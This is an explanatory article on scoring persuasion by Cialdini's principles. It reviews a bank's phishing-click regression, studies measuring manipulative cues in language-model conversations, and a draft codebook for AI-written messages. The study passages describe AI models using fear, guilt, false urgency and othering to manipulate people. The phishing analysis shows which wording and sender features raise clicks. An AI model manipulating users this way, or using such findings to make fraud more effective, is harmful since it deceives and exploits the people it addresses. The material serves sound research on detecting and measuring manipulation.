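# Scoring AI-written persuasion by Cialdini's principles of influence, and whether phishing-success prediction carries over to it

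## Influence principles, phishing and persuasion by language models

The principles of influence are a short list of reasons why people say yes to requests. The American social psychologist Robert Cialdini first listed six: reciprocity, consistency, social proof, authority, liking and scarcity. He later added a seventh, unity. Marketers and fund-raisers have long used the list, and security researchers adopted it to study phishing, in which a fraudster poses as a bank or an employer to get someone to click a link or hand over a password. The researchers score how heavily an email uses each principle, then try to predict from the scores how many recipients will comply. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, now write persuasive messages too, and the same kind of scoring might work on those messages.

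### Where the principles come from

Cialdini started with laboratory experiments, mostly on college students, but these could not show him how much each factor mattered outside the laboratory. In *Influence*, the book that made the principles famous, he says he then spent nearly three years among "compliance professionals", people who make their living by getting others to agree. He hid his identity, answered newspaper advertisements for sales trainees, and learned to sell encyclopedias, vacuum cleaners and portrait photographs. He got into advertising and fund-raising agencies in much the same way, read sales manuals, and interviewed police officers who investigate swindlers. He concluded that there were thousands of tactics, but that most of them fell into six categories.

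Cialdini deliberately left out one motive, the desire to get the most and pay the least, because he thought it too obvious to need a chapter. This matters when scoring messages because much fraud appeals to that motive. An email that promises a tax refund may use none of the six principles and still be tempting.

Cialdini's list of principles came from watching salespeople. In *The Business of Influence*, Rhoads and Cialdini argue that the methods common among salespeople should be effective, because those whose methods fail either drop them or go out of business, while those whose methods work stay on and teach them to trainees. The argument is sensible, but it supports the principles as skilled people practise them, usually face to face and with time to adjust to the customer. A sentence taken from that practice and put in an email may not be as persuasive.

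The word "trigger", which phishing researchers use for a word or passage that applies a principle, also has a source in *Influence*, where Cialdini borrows it from the study of animal behaviour. A mother turkey will care for almost anything that makes the "cheep-cheep" of a turkey chick, even a stuffed polecat with a recorder inside. His human parallel is an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, who asked people queuing for a library copying machine to let her go ahead. 60% agreed when she gave no reason, 94% when she said she was in a rush, and 93% when she said only that she had to make some copies, which is not a real reason. The word "because" seemed to be enough. Cialdini adds that Langer also found many situations in which people do not respond so mechanically, which is easy to forget when "trigger" is used as a technical term.

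### The seven principles

Reciprocity is the feeling that one ought to return a favour. *The Science of Persuasion*, a page from Cialdini's own company, Influence At Work, reports that giving restaurant diners a mint with the bill raised tips by around 3%, and giving them two raised tips by 14%. Consistency is the wish to act in line with what one has already said or done. In one neighbourhood, few homeowners agreed to put an ugly road-safety board on their front lawn. Four times as many agreed in a similar neighbourhood nearby, where residents had put a small card for the same campaign in their windows ten days earlier.

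Social proof is the habit of taking other people's behaviour as a guide to one's own. In the W. P. Carey School's *The gentle science of persuasion, part three* (2007), Cialdini describes testing signs that ask hotel guests to reuse their towels. A sign saying that most previous guests in the room had reused theirs worked better than appeals to the environment. Rhoads and Cialdini call this principle "social validation", and the host of Cialdini's interview with the payroll company Paychex (2021) calls it "consensus". Authority is the readiness to follow experts and people in charge. In Influence At Work's example, a stranger who asks for change for a parking meter gets it more often when wearing a uniform than when wearing casual clothes.

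Liking is the principle that people prefer to say yes to those they like, usually people who resemble them, compliment them or work with them towards a shared goal. In negotiation studies that Influence At Work describes, about 55% of business students reached a deal when told to get straight down to business, compared with 90% when they first swapped personal details and found something in common.

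Unity is close to liking but rests on a shared identity. Neuroscience Marketing's *What is Unity, Cialdini's 7th Principle?* quotes Cialdini's admission, in his 2016 book *Pre-Suasion*, that he had missed a principle that was in his data all along. SuperSummary's *Influence*, a study guide to the expanded edition, describes the relevant groups as those by which people define themselves, such as family, nationality or religion. Two strangers who both enjoy hiking have a similarity that falls under liking, whereas a cousin who asks for a loan is appealing to unity. Phishing researchers have mostly used the older list of six principles, which does not include unity.

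The remaining principle is scarcity, which means that people want something more when less of it is available. Rhoads and Cialdini describe an experiment in which tasters rated cookies from a jar of two as more desirable than cookies from a jar of ten, although all the cookies came from the same box.

### Why urgency usually counts as scarcity

An email that demands a reply by Friday involves scarcity, as a cookie shortage does, but the scarce thing is time. Cialdini's scarcity chapter discusses the deadline as a sales tactic, next to "only a few left". A deadline limits how long the customer has to get what is on offer. The purest version demands an immediate decision, as when a health club's special price lapses the moment the customer walks out.

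Fraudsters mostly threaten to take away something the reader already has, such as access to an account, and the scarcity principle also covers such threats. In the W. P. Carey School's *Take the leap* (2008), Cialdini calls loss "the ultimate form of scarcity" because people work harder to avoid losing a thing than to gain it. In *A Survey on the Principles of Persuasion as a Social Engineering Strategy*, Khadka, Ullah and colleagues (2024) define scarcity in phishing as either limited availability or a short time to respond, and give the example of a threat to cut off an email account unless the reader answers within 12 hours.

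Treating urgency as a form of scarcity is a convention that researchers do not always follow. Khadka and colleagues describe an analysis of 208 coronavirus-themed phishing emails in which the researchers recorded urgency and fear separately from Cialdini's principles. Recording urgency separately has some merit, because a message such as "Please hurry, I'm about to board a plane" is urgent, but it is hard to say what is scarce.

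### Phishing and the person who complies

The fullest of several definitions in *phishing*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes an attempt to get sensitive data, such as bank account numbers, through a fraudulent request in an email or on a website, by someone posing as a legitimate business or reputable person. MITRE's *Phishing*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, defines spear phishing as phishing that targets a specific individual, company or industry, as opposed to mass mailings. Khadka and colleagues describe a spear phishing attack on the Australian National University in 2019. The attackers began with a senior member of staff and used what they learned to mount further rounds, four in all, until they reached the university's personnel, finance and student systems.

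Psychology matters in phishing because the technical part of an attack usually achieves nothing until a person cooperates. Khadka and colleagues cite the former hacker Kevin Mitnick, who pointed out that a company can spend a fortune on firewalls and encryption and lose the benefit if one trusted employee complies with a caller. Van der Heijden and Allodi (2019), in *Cognitive Triaging of Phishing Attacks*, start from the same idea, that predicting an attack's success means estimating how likely a person is to comply. They then related trigger words to recorded clicks at a large European bank.

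They are careful about what the principles can be good for. Advertisers, employers and health campaigns all use them, so finding authority or scarcity in an email is poor evidence that the email is fraudulent. What the principles might reveal is how effective a known fraud will be. To show what they look like in practice, van der Heijden and Allodi give one example for each from a public collection of phishing emails, paraphrased here:

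| Principle | What the email tells the reader |
|---|---|
| Reciprocity | We work hard to keep our network secure, so please help us to keep your account safe |
| Consistency | You agreed to our terms, so stop breaking them and click to avoid suspension |
| Social proof | All customers must verify their accounts again |
| Authority | An executive vice president has signed this message |
| Liking | We care about our customers, so confirm who you are and let us go on protecting you |
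| Scarcity | Update your details within 48 hours or lose full access |

Some of these six sentences fit their principles better than others, and two sensible people could sort them differently. The emails for reciprocity and liking are nearly the same. The one for social proof announces a requirement and doesn't mention what any other customer has done. Van der Heijden and Allodi define authority partly by the fear of punishment for disobeying, and the 48-hour threat also uses that fear.

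### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Phishing is dishonest by definition, but persuasion by a language model can be honest, so it helps to have separate terms for the two kinds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses "persuasion" for any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion does this with facts, reasons and evidence, and leaves the person free to reject them. Manipulation is persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, whether by exploiting mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation that aims to cause false beliefs. Coercion is distinct from all of these because it forcibly narrows a person's options.

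Cialdini's principles cut across these distinctions. He heard salespeople claim that only a few items were left, which was sometimes true and sometimes wholly false. A false claim is deception, while a true one could be useful information, or could still be manipulation if it is meant to stop the customer from thinking. A sales manager at the vacuum-cleaner company told trainees that this was the purpose of claiming that they could never come back. Someone who has only the sentence can mark it as scarcity but can't tell which of these it is, so a trigger score alone doesn't measure manipulation.

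Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is the manipulator's failure to respect the other person's ability to decide, which they consider present in every case of manipulation. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes a belief or an action and the change is bad for the person. Propensity, or how often a model uses manipulative cues, is the proxy for process harm. The proxy for outcome harm is efficacy, or how far people's beliefs or actions shift compared with a group that never talked to the model. Because a conversation may also contain good arguments, efficacy doesn't isolate the effect of manipulative cues.

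The law depends mostly on outcomes. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain AI practices, and *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists four conditions that must all hold for the ban on manipulation to apply. Someone must market or use an AI system; the system must deploy subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques; these must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour; and they must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that intent is not essential, because the final text also covers unintended distortions. The harm condition must still be met, and the wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, also requires that people make a decision they otherwise would not have made.

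A count of techniques is therefore evidence for only one condition. It could help establish "reasonably likely" only if there were good evidence that the techniques change what people do. Even an experiment on efficacy would not satisfy the legal test because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, researchers cannot ethically inflict significant harm on participants.

### Describing messages and predicting behaviour

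Scoring AI-written persuasion by Cialdini's principles raises two questions. The first is whether raters who read the same message separately, under the same rules, find the same principles in it. The second is whether the principles they find predict what readers do.

Coders may agree on which principles a message uses without those labels predicting whether it will persuade anyone. Readers could agree perfectly on the number of commas in an email, but nobody would expect that number to predict clicks. Cialdini's principles are more plausible predictors because they have experiments behind them, but those experiments typically changed one thing and held the rest constant. The hotel guests, for example, saw a different sign but had the same towels. A phishing email or a chat with a language model combines several principles with a particular sender, topic and request, and the reader may not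 believe any of it. A mint is a real gift, whereas a sentence about how hard the bank works on security only mentions a favour. Coders can correctly label that sentence as reciprocity even if the customer feels no obligation.

If a model puts a deadline in every message it writes, coders will agree every time that the deadline is there, but their agreement won't help predict which messages work.

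Readers also respond differently. Rhoads and Cialdini describe a survey of Citibank branches that asked why employees felt obliged to help a coworker. Americans tended to ask what the coworker had done for them lately. Chinese employees tended to ask whether the coworker was connected to someone in their own unit, especially someone senior, and Spaniards whether the coworker was connected to their friends. Germans tended to ask what the official rules required. Readers in these four countries would probably respond differently to a reminder of a past favour, even though it would get the same code in each.

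Predicting behaviour from triggers generally requires coders to be fairly consistent, because errors from repeated disagreement blur any real connection between the two. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often one of Google's own models used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how far it influenced people. If the link had been strong, a developer could have gauged much of a model's manipulative effect before release by counting cues.

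## How clicks on bank phishing emails were predicted from trigger words

A bank that fraudsters imitate has to get their fake websites taken down, but it can't deal with all of them at once. While its response team collects the evidence an outside firm needs to request one site's removal, customers may be typing passwords into another. *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) followed 286,237 phishing links and found that half of the sites went offline within 5.46 hours of detection, so a ranking of which sites to handle first is of little use if it takes a day to produce.

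Van der Heijden and Allodi studied a bank whose team had no objective way to choose which phishing attack to tackle first. They proposed counting the trigger words for each of Cialdini's six original principles in each reported email, and using these six counts to predict how many clicks the email would get.

### The emails and the clicks

The emails came from a mailbox to which the bank asks its more than 8 million customers to forward suspicious messages. It received 115,698 reports between February and mid-December 2018, with a gap in August and September. Van der Heijden and Allodi removed 18,817 text messages that customers had probably forwarded by mistake and 15,623 emails that imitated other financial firms. Of the remaining 81,258 emails, about 70,500 contained a link to a suspicious site outside the bank. An email that fooled everyone who received it would be missing from this collection,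 because nobody would have forwarded it.

Most of the emails were near-copies, differing perhaps in the customer's name. To find the copies, the researchers turned each email into a list of word counts and compared the lists by cosine similarity, a measure that is 1 when two emails use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they have no words in common. They sorted 300 emails by hand to find the best cut-off, 0.91. Removing the duplicates left 1,281 emails with suspicious links, about one for every 55 reports.

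The clicks were counted by a separate system that detects visits to phishing pages. Many of these pages load the bank's real logo or style files from the bank's own servers. When someone opens one, the servers receive a request from a site that doesn't belong to the bank, and a contractor counts the separate visits. A "click" in this study is therefore a visit to a fake page, and it doesn't show whether the visitor entered a password. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) counted visits the same way at another large financial firm and found that at least 7.42% of visitors later suffered fraud.

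The contractor's records listed the pages people had visited but not the emails that had sent them there. Links in phishing emails usually redirect several times before reaching the final page, known as the landing page. The researchers therefore followed every suspicious link each time it turned up in the mailbox and noted where it ended. When a landing page also appeared in the contractor's records, they credited its visits to the email. If a link led to several landing pages with recorded visits, they used the average number of visits. Using the total or the maximum gave much the same results.

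This method matched few emails. When a fake site uses its own copy of the logo, visits to it leave no record on the bank's servers. Oest and colleagues could see only 39.1% of the known phishing hostnames aimed at the firm they studied, and Lee and colleagues cite an earlier finding that most phishing sites do not depend on files hosted by the brand they imitate. The bank's click records also began only at the end of July. About 40 of the distinct emails had recorded clicks, from 1 to 220 each, with a median of 37. The paper's counts of clicked emails vary slightly, but the regressions use 38.

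### From hand-labelled emails to word counts

One of the researchers labelled 99 emails by hand with the principles each email used, and the other checked a sample of 20. Of the 99 emails, 38 had recorded clicks. The labels applied to whole emails, but the researchers needed a count of the words associated with each principle, such as scarcity or authority. To get these counts, they used a topic model, a statistical method for sorting the words in a set of documents into groups.

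The method is Labeled LDA, which Ramage, Hall and colleagues (2009) designed for documents with several labels. Their example is a news story labelled both transportation and politics. The labels don't show which of the story's words belong to which subject, but other stories help. If "highway" appears often in stories labelled transportation and rarely in stories labelled only politics, it probably belongs to transportation here too.

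The algorithm assigns every word in a document to one of that document's labels, then repeatedly updates each assignment based on all the others. A word is more likely to be assigned to a label if the same word already makes up a large share of that label's words across the whole collection, and if much of the document is already assigned to that label. After many passes (1,000 at the bank), the assignments stabilize, and each label has its own list of probable words.

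With Cialdini's principles as the labels, the result is six word lists. The algorithm can then process an email that nobody has labelled, and the number of words it credits to each principle becomes the trigger score. Van der Heijden and Allodi illustrate this with an email telling customers to replace their debit cards under a recycling scheme. The new card was free, but after 19 October 2018 the customer would have to pay. These are some of the words for each principle, translated into English:

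| Principle | Probable words, most probable first |
|---|---|
| Reciprocity | free, participate, program, request |
| Consistency | update, improve, recycle, renew |
| Social proof | all, customer, current, require |
| Authority | safety, regulate, european, must |
| Liking | valued, friendly, strive, environment |
| Scarcity | after, charge, direct, debit |

Some of these words fit their principles. "Free" suggests a gift, and "must" sounds like someone in charge. But "debit" has nothing to do with scarcity, and "recycle" has little to do with keeping one's word. Those two words are on the lists because of what the emails were about. The algorithm only finds words that tend to appear in emails that a person marked as using a principle, whether or not the words express it.

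It also has no label for neutral words. Ramage and colleagues tried adding a shared background topic for such words, but left it out because it performed no better on their tasks. The bank's model had labels only for the six principles, so it had to assign everyday banking words to one of them. This probably explains why the median email from February to July contained 40 scarcity words, far more than a deadline announcement needs.

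To check the labels, the researchers repeatedly trained the model on four fifths of the 99 emails and tested whether it could identify the principles used in the rest. Pooled over all the decisions, precision was about 0.76, meaning the human labeller had also marked roughly three in four of the principles the model reported, and the model found about 81% of those the labeller had marked. The F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.76. That is decent for so few training examples, but it concerns only whether a principle is present. The regression uses the number of words, and an F1 of 0.76 doesn't show whether an email with 40 scarcity words really relies on scarcity more than one with 20.

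Anyone starting this work today would probably use a language model for the labelling. Dalmiere, Auriol and colleagues (2025), in *In-context learning for the classification of manipulation techniques in phishing emails*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, by now an old and small model, a definition and examples of each of 40 techniques and asked it whether each technique was present in each of 100 French phishing emails. They report an accuracy of 0.76. This isn't comparable to the bank's figure, which is the same number, because accuracy also gives credit for correctly saying that a technique is absent. The model flagged 42 emails for scarcity, and the expert who reviewed its answers agreed about only 13 of them. A model used this way answers yes or no, so it would need different instructions to produce the counts that the bank's regression requires.

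### The regression

Van der Heijden and Allodi first counted the different principles in each email, ignoring which ones they were and how many words each had. Each additional principle was associated with about 13% more clicks. When they looked at the principles separately, consistency and scarcity words were associated with more clicks and reciprocity words with fewer. Social proof, authority and liking showed no clear trend, and most emails had few words of these kinds.

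They then put everything into a Poisson regression, a standard method for predicting counts. It models the logarithm of the expected count, so each additional trigger word multiplies the predicted number of clicks by a fixed factor. An ordinary regression would instead add a fixed amount for each word, and could predict fewer than zero clicks. With a Poisson coefficient of 0.02, for example, one more word multiplies the expected clicks by e<sup>0.02</sup>, or about 1.02, an increase of 2%. These increases compound, so ten more words raise the expected clicks by 22%.

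The researchers also measured something unrelated to Cialdini's principles, how closely the sender's address resembled the bank's real domain. They counted the single-character insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one into the other. The higher this count, called the distance, the less convincing the address. If the bank's domain were org.com, an email from theorg.com would be at distance 3 and one from org-safety.com at distance 7.

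The full model, which they call M7, is:

log(clicks) = 4.22 − 0.02 × reciprocity + 0.01 × consistency + 0.10 × social proof + 0.00 × authority + 0.02 × scarcity + 0.04 × liking − 0.10 × sender distance

Each principle stands for the number of trigger words credited to it. The constant, 4.22, corresponds to about 68 clicks, the number predicted for an email that has no trigger words and comes from an address exactly matching the bank's.

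The researchers added variables to this model one at a time and recorded how well it fitted after each step. They measured fit with an adjusted pseudo-R², which is around zero when the variables do no better than predicting the same average for every email, and rises towards 1 as the fit improves. The adjustment subtracts a small amount for each variable added. People often misread this measure as the percentage of variation explained.

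| Variable, in order of entry | Fit once it is in | Coefficient in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Consistency | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Social proof | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Authority | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Scarcity | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Liking | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Sender distance | 0.41 | −0.10 |

All six principles together bring the fit to 0.33, and adding the sender's address raises it to 0.41. Only reciprocity and consistency raised it more, and they had the advantage of being entered first, when there was more left to explain. So a good part of the model's ability to predict clicks comes from the address line rather than the persuasive wording.

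Adding the address also changed the other coefficients. Liking went from −0.02 to 0.04, so friendly words were now associated with more clicks instead of fewer. Consistency fell from 0.03 to 0.01 and authority from 0.02 to zero. This is probably because emails from unconvincing addresses tended to have more liking words and fewer consistency words, so until the model included the address, the wording coefficients included some of its effect. A bank designing customer training would warn customers about friendly words if it used the full model, but would conclude from the six-principle model that such words put people off.

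Van der Heijden and Allodi ask readers to compare the coefficients with one another rather than take their sizes literally, because there were only 38 emails. They suggest explanations for the odder coefficients. A bank already has authority over its customers, so an email may gain little by sounding official. Reciprocity may have backfired because a bank's concern for the environment is a strange reason to replace a debit card and might make customers suspicious. Both explanations are sensible, but the researchers came up with them after seeing the results, and the email about recycling cards was only one of the attacks.

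### A worked prediction

Nearly all the clicked emails date from October to December, so the medians for those months make a reasonable example. They are 2 reciprocity words, 19 consistency words, no social proof words, 5 authority words, 11 scarcity words and no liking words, with a sender distance of 6. (No single email need have had exactly these values.) Leaving out the terms that come to zero:

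log(clicks) = 4.22 − 0.04 + 0.19 + 0.22 − 0.60 = 3.99

The prediction is e<sup>3.99</sup>, or about 54 clicks.

If the fraudster adds ten more scarcity words and changes nothing else, the logarithm rises by 0.20 to 4.19, and the prediction becomes about 66 clicks. Adding ten more reciprocity words instead would lower the prediction to about 44. Using a sender name identical to the bank's would raise it to about 98 with no change to the text.

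The arithmetic behind these figures is itself rough because the published coefficients have only two decimal places. The 0.02 for scarcity could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025, so ten more scarcity words could give between 63 and 69 clicks.

A bigger problem is that the counts aren't adjusted for email length. If the fraudster pasted the same text into the email twice, every count would roughly double. The email would be no more persuasive, and probably less so, but the prediction would rise from 54 clicks to about 78. Some real emails plainly had high counts because they were long. One scored 504 for liking, which the researchers attributed to a few extremely long messages with formatting code mixed into the text. They corrected for length when searching for duplicates, but used the raw trigger counts in the regression. The coefficient of 0.02 for scarcity may therefore partly mean that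 longer emails got more clicks. Dividing each count by the total number of words would have helped to separate the effect of trigger words from the effect of length.

The coefficient for the sender's address may also reflect more than the address itself. In long-running campaigns, the addresses tended to get less convincing over the weeks, perhaps because the best ones were blocklisted, though the trend was not statistically significant. An unconvincing address could therefore mean that an email was sent late in an attack that many customers had already seen.

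### Ranking attacks by predicted clicks

Van der Heijden and Allodi claim that a response team can use such predictions to decide which attacks to deal with first. To illustrate this, they ran their model on emails with no recorded clicks, keeping only those whose trigger counts were close to those of the clicked emails. They applied the full model to 189 emails and a shorter version, with reciprocity, consistency, scarcity and sender distance, to 334. They preferred the shorter version because its coefficients varied less when they refitted it on random resamples of the data. Its median prediction was 54 clicks, with a range from 30 to 99.

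The accuracy of these predictions is unknown because there were no actual click counts to compare them with. An email could lack a click record even if people had clicked, because the fake page might have loaded nothing from the bank's servers. The data therefore could not show whether an email predicted to get 90 clicks actually got 300 or none. The researchers could have set aside some of the emails with known clicks, fitted the model on the rest and checked whether it ranked the held-out emails correctly, but they report no such test. They also fitted the model only on emails that got clicks, and that data could not show what makes an email fail completely. Nor did they have a record of how many people received each email, although they argue that large differences are unlikely.

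Their case for ranking also depends on a few attacks causing most of the harm. That was true at the firm Oest and colleagues studied, where the largest 10% of attacks drew 89.13% of the victims. The bank model's predictions are much more even. The shorter version predicts between 48 and 62 clicks for half of the emails, and its average prediction is 56. The top quarter of emails, with predictions from 62 to 99, must account for between 28% and 44% of all predicted clicks. Even if every prediction were exactly right, a team that dealt with those emails first would do only a little better than one that picked at random. If clicks on this bank's phishing emails were nearly as concentrated as victims were at the other firm, the model missed most of what makes an attack big.

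Van der Heijden and Allodi meant their predictions only for emails already known to be fraudulent, but others have used the results to tell phishing from legitimate email. In *Profiler*, Shmalko, Wu and colleagues (2022) built a phishing detector and tested it on email from a large Australian research organisation. Citing the bank study, they count scarcity and consistency keywords, add the number of words about money, and multiply the total by a score for the sender's address and another for the type of email. They classify an email as phishing if the result is 0.5 or more.

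The score does not use the coefficients, so a scarcity word adds the same amount as a consistency word. An email with none of the listed words scores zero and is classed as legitimate, whoever sent it. The detector wrongly flagged 17% of legitimate emails, compared with 47% for a combination of three machine-learning systems, but the difference may be mostly due to the sender and type scores. These error rates also don't show whether trigger words predict clicks.

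Van der Heijden and Allodi also say that their coefficients shouldn't be used at another organisation without adjustment. No amount of data would produce a definitive set, they say, because what gets people to click depends on the industry, the organisation and its customers. They expect similar conclusions only in settings close to the bank's own. For example, authority had little effect at the bank, whereas an earlier experiment by Wash and Cooper found that facts and advice about phishing worked better when they came from an expert. Even another bank would have to adjust the model to its own customers before using it.

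## Writing a codebook for AI-written messages

The word lists that van der Heijden and Allodi got from bank phishing are of little use for messages about anything else. "Direct", "debit" and "charge" are all scarcity words on those lists, so a charity's request for a monthly gift by direct debit would score for scarcity, as would an offer of something "free of charge". But a chatbot that wrote "this is your last weekend to join" might score nothing.

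Written definitions generalize better, because a person or a language model can apply them to subjects their author did not consider. A codebook is a set of such definitions with rules for applying them. Each definition should describe what a passage does. A scarcity passage, for example, tells readers that something they might want, or the time to get it, is running out. A coder can see that in the text, but not whether readers feel hurried.

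### Which piece of text gets the label

Coders can label a sentence, a message, a turn in a conversation or the entire conversation, and the choice changes the results. If a model takes ten turns in a conversation and mentions a deadline in one of them, it has used scarcity in 10% of its turns but 100% of its conversations. Akbulut and colleagues use turns, and report the share of a model's responses that contain at least one manipulative cue. This is a reasonable way to compare models, although a model could lower its rate by making more small talk.

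Coders need more text to identify some principles than others. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) sorts misinformation into 48 strategies and finds all of Cialdini's seven principles among them except reciprocity. It explains that reciprocity unfolds over an exchange between people, whereas the collection consisted of single claims. If a chatbot spent eight turns improving someone's job application and then asked them to take out a subscription, a coder who saw only the last turn would miss the earlier favour.

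The safest unit to code is therefore the passage, meaning the words that make one appeal. Coders also note which turn the passage comes from and any earlier turn it relies on. They can combine passage labels to describe a message or a conversation, but they can't recover the passages from a label on the whole conversation.

Coders should also label each message by what the model wrote, rather than what it was supposed to write. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) studied AI agents that planned which principles to use before writing each message. The agents planned to use social proof 84.8% of the time, but it appeared in only 49.6% of the texts. They planned to use commitment, which is part of Cialdini's consistency principle, 90.2% of the time, and it appeared in 74.7%. An experimenter who told a model to use social proof and labelled every message accordingly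 could mislabel a large share of them.

### Strength and overlapping labels

The simplest label records only whether a principle is present, so a message that mentions a deadline in passing gets the same label as one that talks about nothing else. Counting passages keeps the difference, but it can also change which principle comes out on top. Khadka (2024), in *Persuasion and Phishing*, coded 200 phishing emails from a public archive and found 538 passages of "distraction" and 530 of "deception". Counting emails instead of passages puts deception first, with 175 emails to 171. (The paper also gives percentages of the emails' content, but these are just the email counts divided by their total.)

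Coders can score each principle on a short scale, with 0 if it is absent, 1 if it is present, and 2 if it is the main reason the message gives for acting. Unlike the bank's word counts, this score doesn't grow with the length of the email. Coders will probably disagree more about whether a principle scores 1 or 2 than about whether it scores 0 or 1, so the passage counts are worth keeping as well.

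Researchers also have to decide whether a text can have more than one label. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o pick the single strategy that each text used, with "No Strategy" and "Other" as further options. With one label per text, the shares add up to 100%, and the two extra options mean the model doesn't have to put a text in a category where it doesn't belong. But most persuasive messages make several appeals, and this method records only one. For example, the debit-card email from the bank study contained all six of the original principles.

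A codebook can also assign too many labels. Zielinska, Welk and colleagues (2016), in *A Temporal Analysis of Persuasion Principles in Phishing Emails*, had two reviewers fill in a questionnaire about each of 887 phishing emails from three American universities. Most of the questions counted towards one or more principles. A logo counted towards both authority and liking, and a request to click a link counted towards authority, consistency and reciprocity. Spelling and grammar mistakes counted towards liking, along with colours and fonts, although the researchers admit that mistakes may make an email less persuasive. Since 81% of the emails had grammar mistakes, most of the collection counted towards liking whether or not the wording was friendly.

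A workable rule is to give a passage two labels only if it contains two appeals, each of which would still qualify for its label if the other were removed.

### Definitions for the seven principles

The definitions below follow Cialdini's descriptions, and most of the exclusions are there because a published scheme has counted something similar.

| Principle | Use the label when the passage... | Leave out |
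|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | reminds readers of something the writer has done for them, as a reason to agree | useful information on its own; a reward for agreeing |
| Consistency | links the request to something the reader has said, done or valued | plain requests to act; advice to start small; one-sided evidence |
| Social proof | tells the reader what other people do or think | rules that apply to everyone |
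| Authority | gives the position of an expert or official as a reason to agree | a logo or sender's name; threats of punishment; facts the reader can check |
| Liking | praises the reader, or claims affection or something in common | ordinary politeness; attractive layout |
| Scarcity | tells the reader that a thing, or the time to get or keep it, is limited | prices and payment terms; "please hurry" with no stated limit |
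| Unity | appeals to a group that the writer and reader both belong to | shared tastes; attacks on outsiders |

Reciprocity needs the strictest definition. Akbar (2014), in *Analysing persuasion principles in phishing emails*, maps "rational appeals" onto it, giving the example of a bank that cites suspicious logins as the reason customers must confirm their accounts. Some customers may be grateful for the warning, but the passage gives them a reason to act and doesn't remind them of a favour. If information counts as a favour, nearly every helpful answer from a chatbot uses reciprocity. A reward for agreeing is a bargain rather than a favour, and Longtchi, Montañez Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Psychological Sophistication of Malicious Emails*, list bargains separately as "quid pro quo".

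*A misinformation playbook* stretches Cialdini's consistency principle to include cherry-picking, false dichotomies and loaded questions, on the grounds that consistency is related to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. These faults in argument need not refer to anything the reader has said or done. The paper places 21 of its 48 strategies under Cialdini's principles, and stricter definitions would reduce that number.

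A language model has no family, nationality or religion, so a unity appeal such as "we parents" is false if the model is writing as itself, though it may be true if the model is writing for a parents' association. Coders therefore need to know on whose behalf the model is writing.

Each definition also needs examples, which should include some subtle ones. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* that software can detect overt persuasion by language models more easily than human persuasion, but that subtle persuasion by models consistently made detection worse. Coders who had practised only on phishing emails, with their suspended accounts and 48-hour deadlines, would be poorly prepared for subtle persuasion.

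### What the principles leave out

Akbulut and colleagues look for eight manipulative cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, "othering and maligning" (setting the reader's group against another and blaming the outsiders), attempts to make readers doubt their surroundings (such as other people or the news), and attempts to make them doubt their own perception. Only urgency and conformity have close counterparts among Cialdini's principles. Fear, othering and guilt were the most frequent cues in conversations about public policy, so scoring those conversations by Cialdini's principles alone would have missed the most common kinds of manipulation.

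An advantage of the eight cues is that the researchers defined them for responses from a language model, after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. But the cues cover only manipulation. They include no label for authority, liking, reciprocity, consistency or good arguments.

Ferreira, Coventry and Lenzini (2015), in *Principles of Persuasion in Social Engineering and Their Use in Phishing*, merged Cialdini's list with two others, one of psychological triggers and one of the principles behind scams. They argue that coders can apply the merged list more consistently and more comprehensively than the originals. Ferreira and Teles (2019), in *Persuasion*, had two researchers work through the three sources independently, and applied the resulting list to the subject lines of phishing emails. Khadka used it on whole emails. It has five groups:

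- authority
- social proof
- liking, similarity and deception
- distraction, which covers scarcity, greed, strong emotion and overloading the reader with information
- commitment, integrity and reciprocation

This list suits fraud better than Cialdini's because it has a place for greed and fear. It suits AI-written messages less well because it treats deception as one more technique. That matters little for phishing emails, which are all deceptive, but with a chatbot, a researcher also wants to find out whether the message is honest. The groups are also broad. Only 103 of Khadka's 538 distraction passages were scarcity, so a high distraction score is weak evidence that a message uses deadlines.

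Longtchi and colleagues have the longest list for malicious email. Graders count 16 techniques and judge 7 broader tactics from the email as a whole. Personalisation, impersonation and the threat of loss each have an entry, but the list combines Cialdini's six principles into one technique called "persuasion", so the counts can't show whether authority was more common than scarcity. Some other techniques depend on logos, coloured buttons or large fonts, which chatbot replies often lack.

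Computational linguists have written lists of techniques for persuasion in general. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of this work, describes lists of 8, 10, 22 and 40 techniques and concludes that the field still has no unified framework. The list of 22 was made for memes, and the list of 10 includes "donation information", which is useful only for fund-raising. The list of 40 divides techniques into ethical and unethical ones and includes logical appeals, such as telling smokers about the risk of lung cancer, which fit none of Cialdini's principles. However, 40 definitions are a lot for a coder to remember.

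A codebook for testing whether phishing results carry over to AI-written messages has to keep Cialdini's principles, because van der Heijden and Allodi related those principles to clicks. Extra labels can cover the gaps: fear, guilt, promised rewards, denigrating others, sowing doubt, urgency without a stated limit, personal details about the reader, and evidence. The evidence label may matter most. Without it, coders will either ignore a good argument or label it as authority because it cites a source. If they label it as authority and the argument is what persuades people, researchers will wrongly attribute its effect to authority.

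### True triggers and false ones

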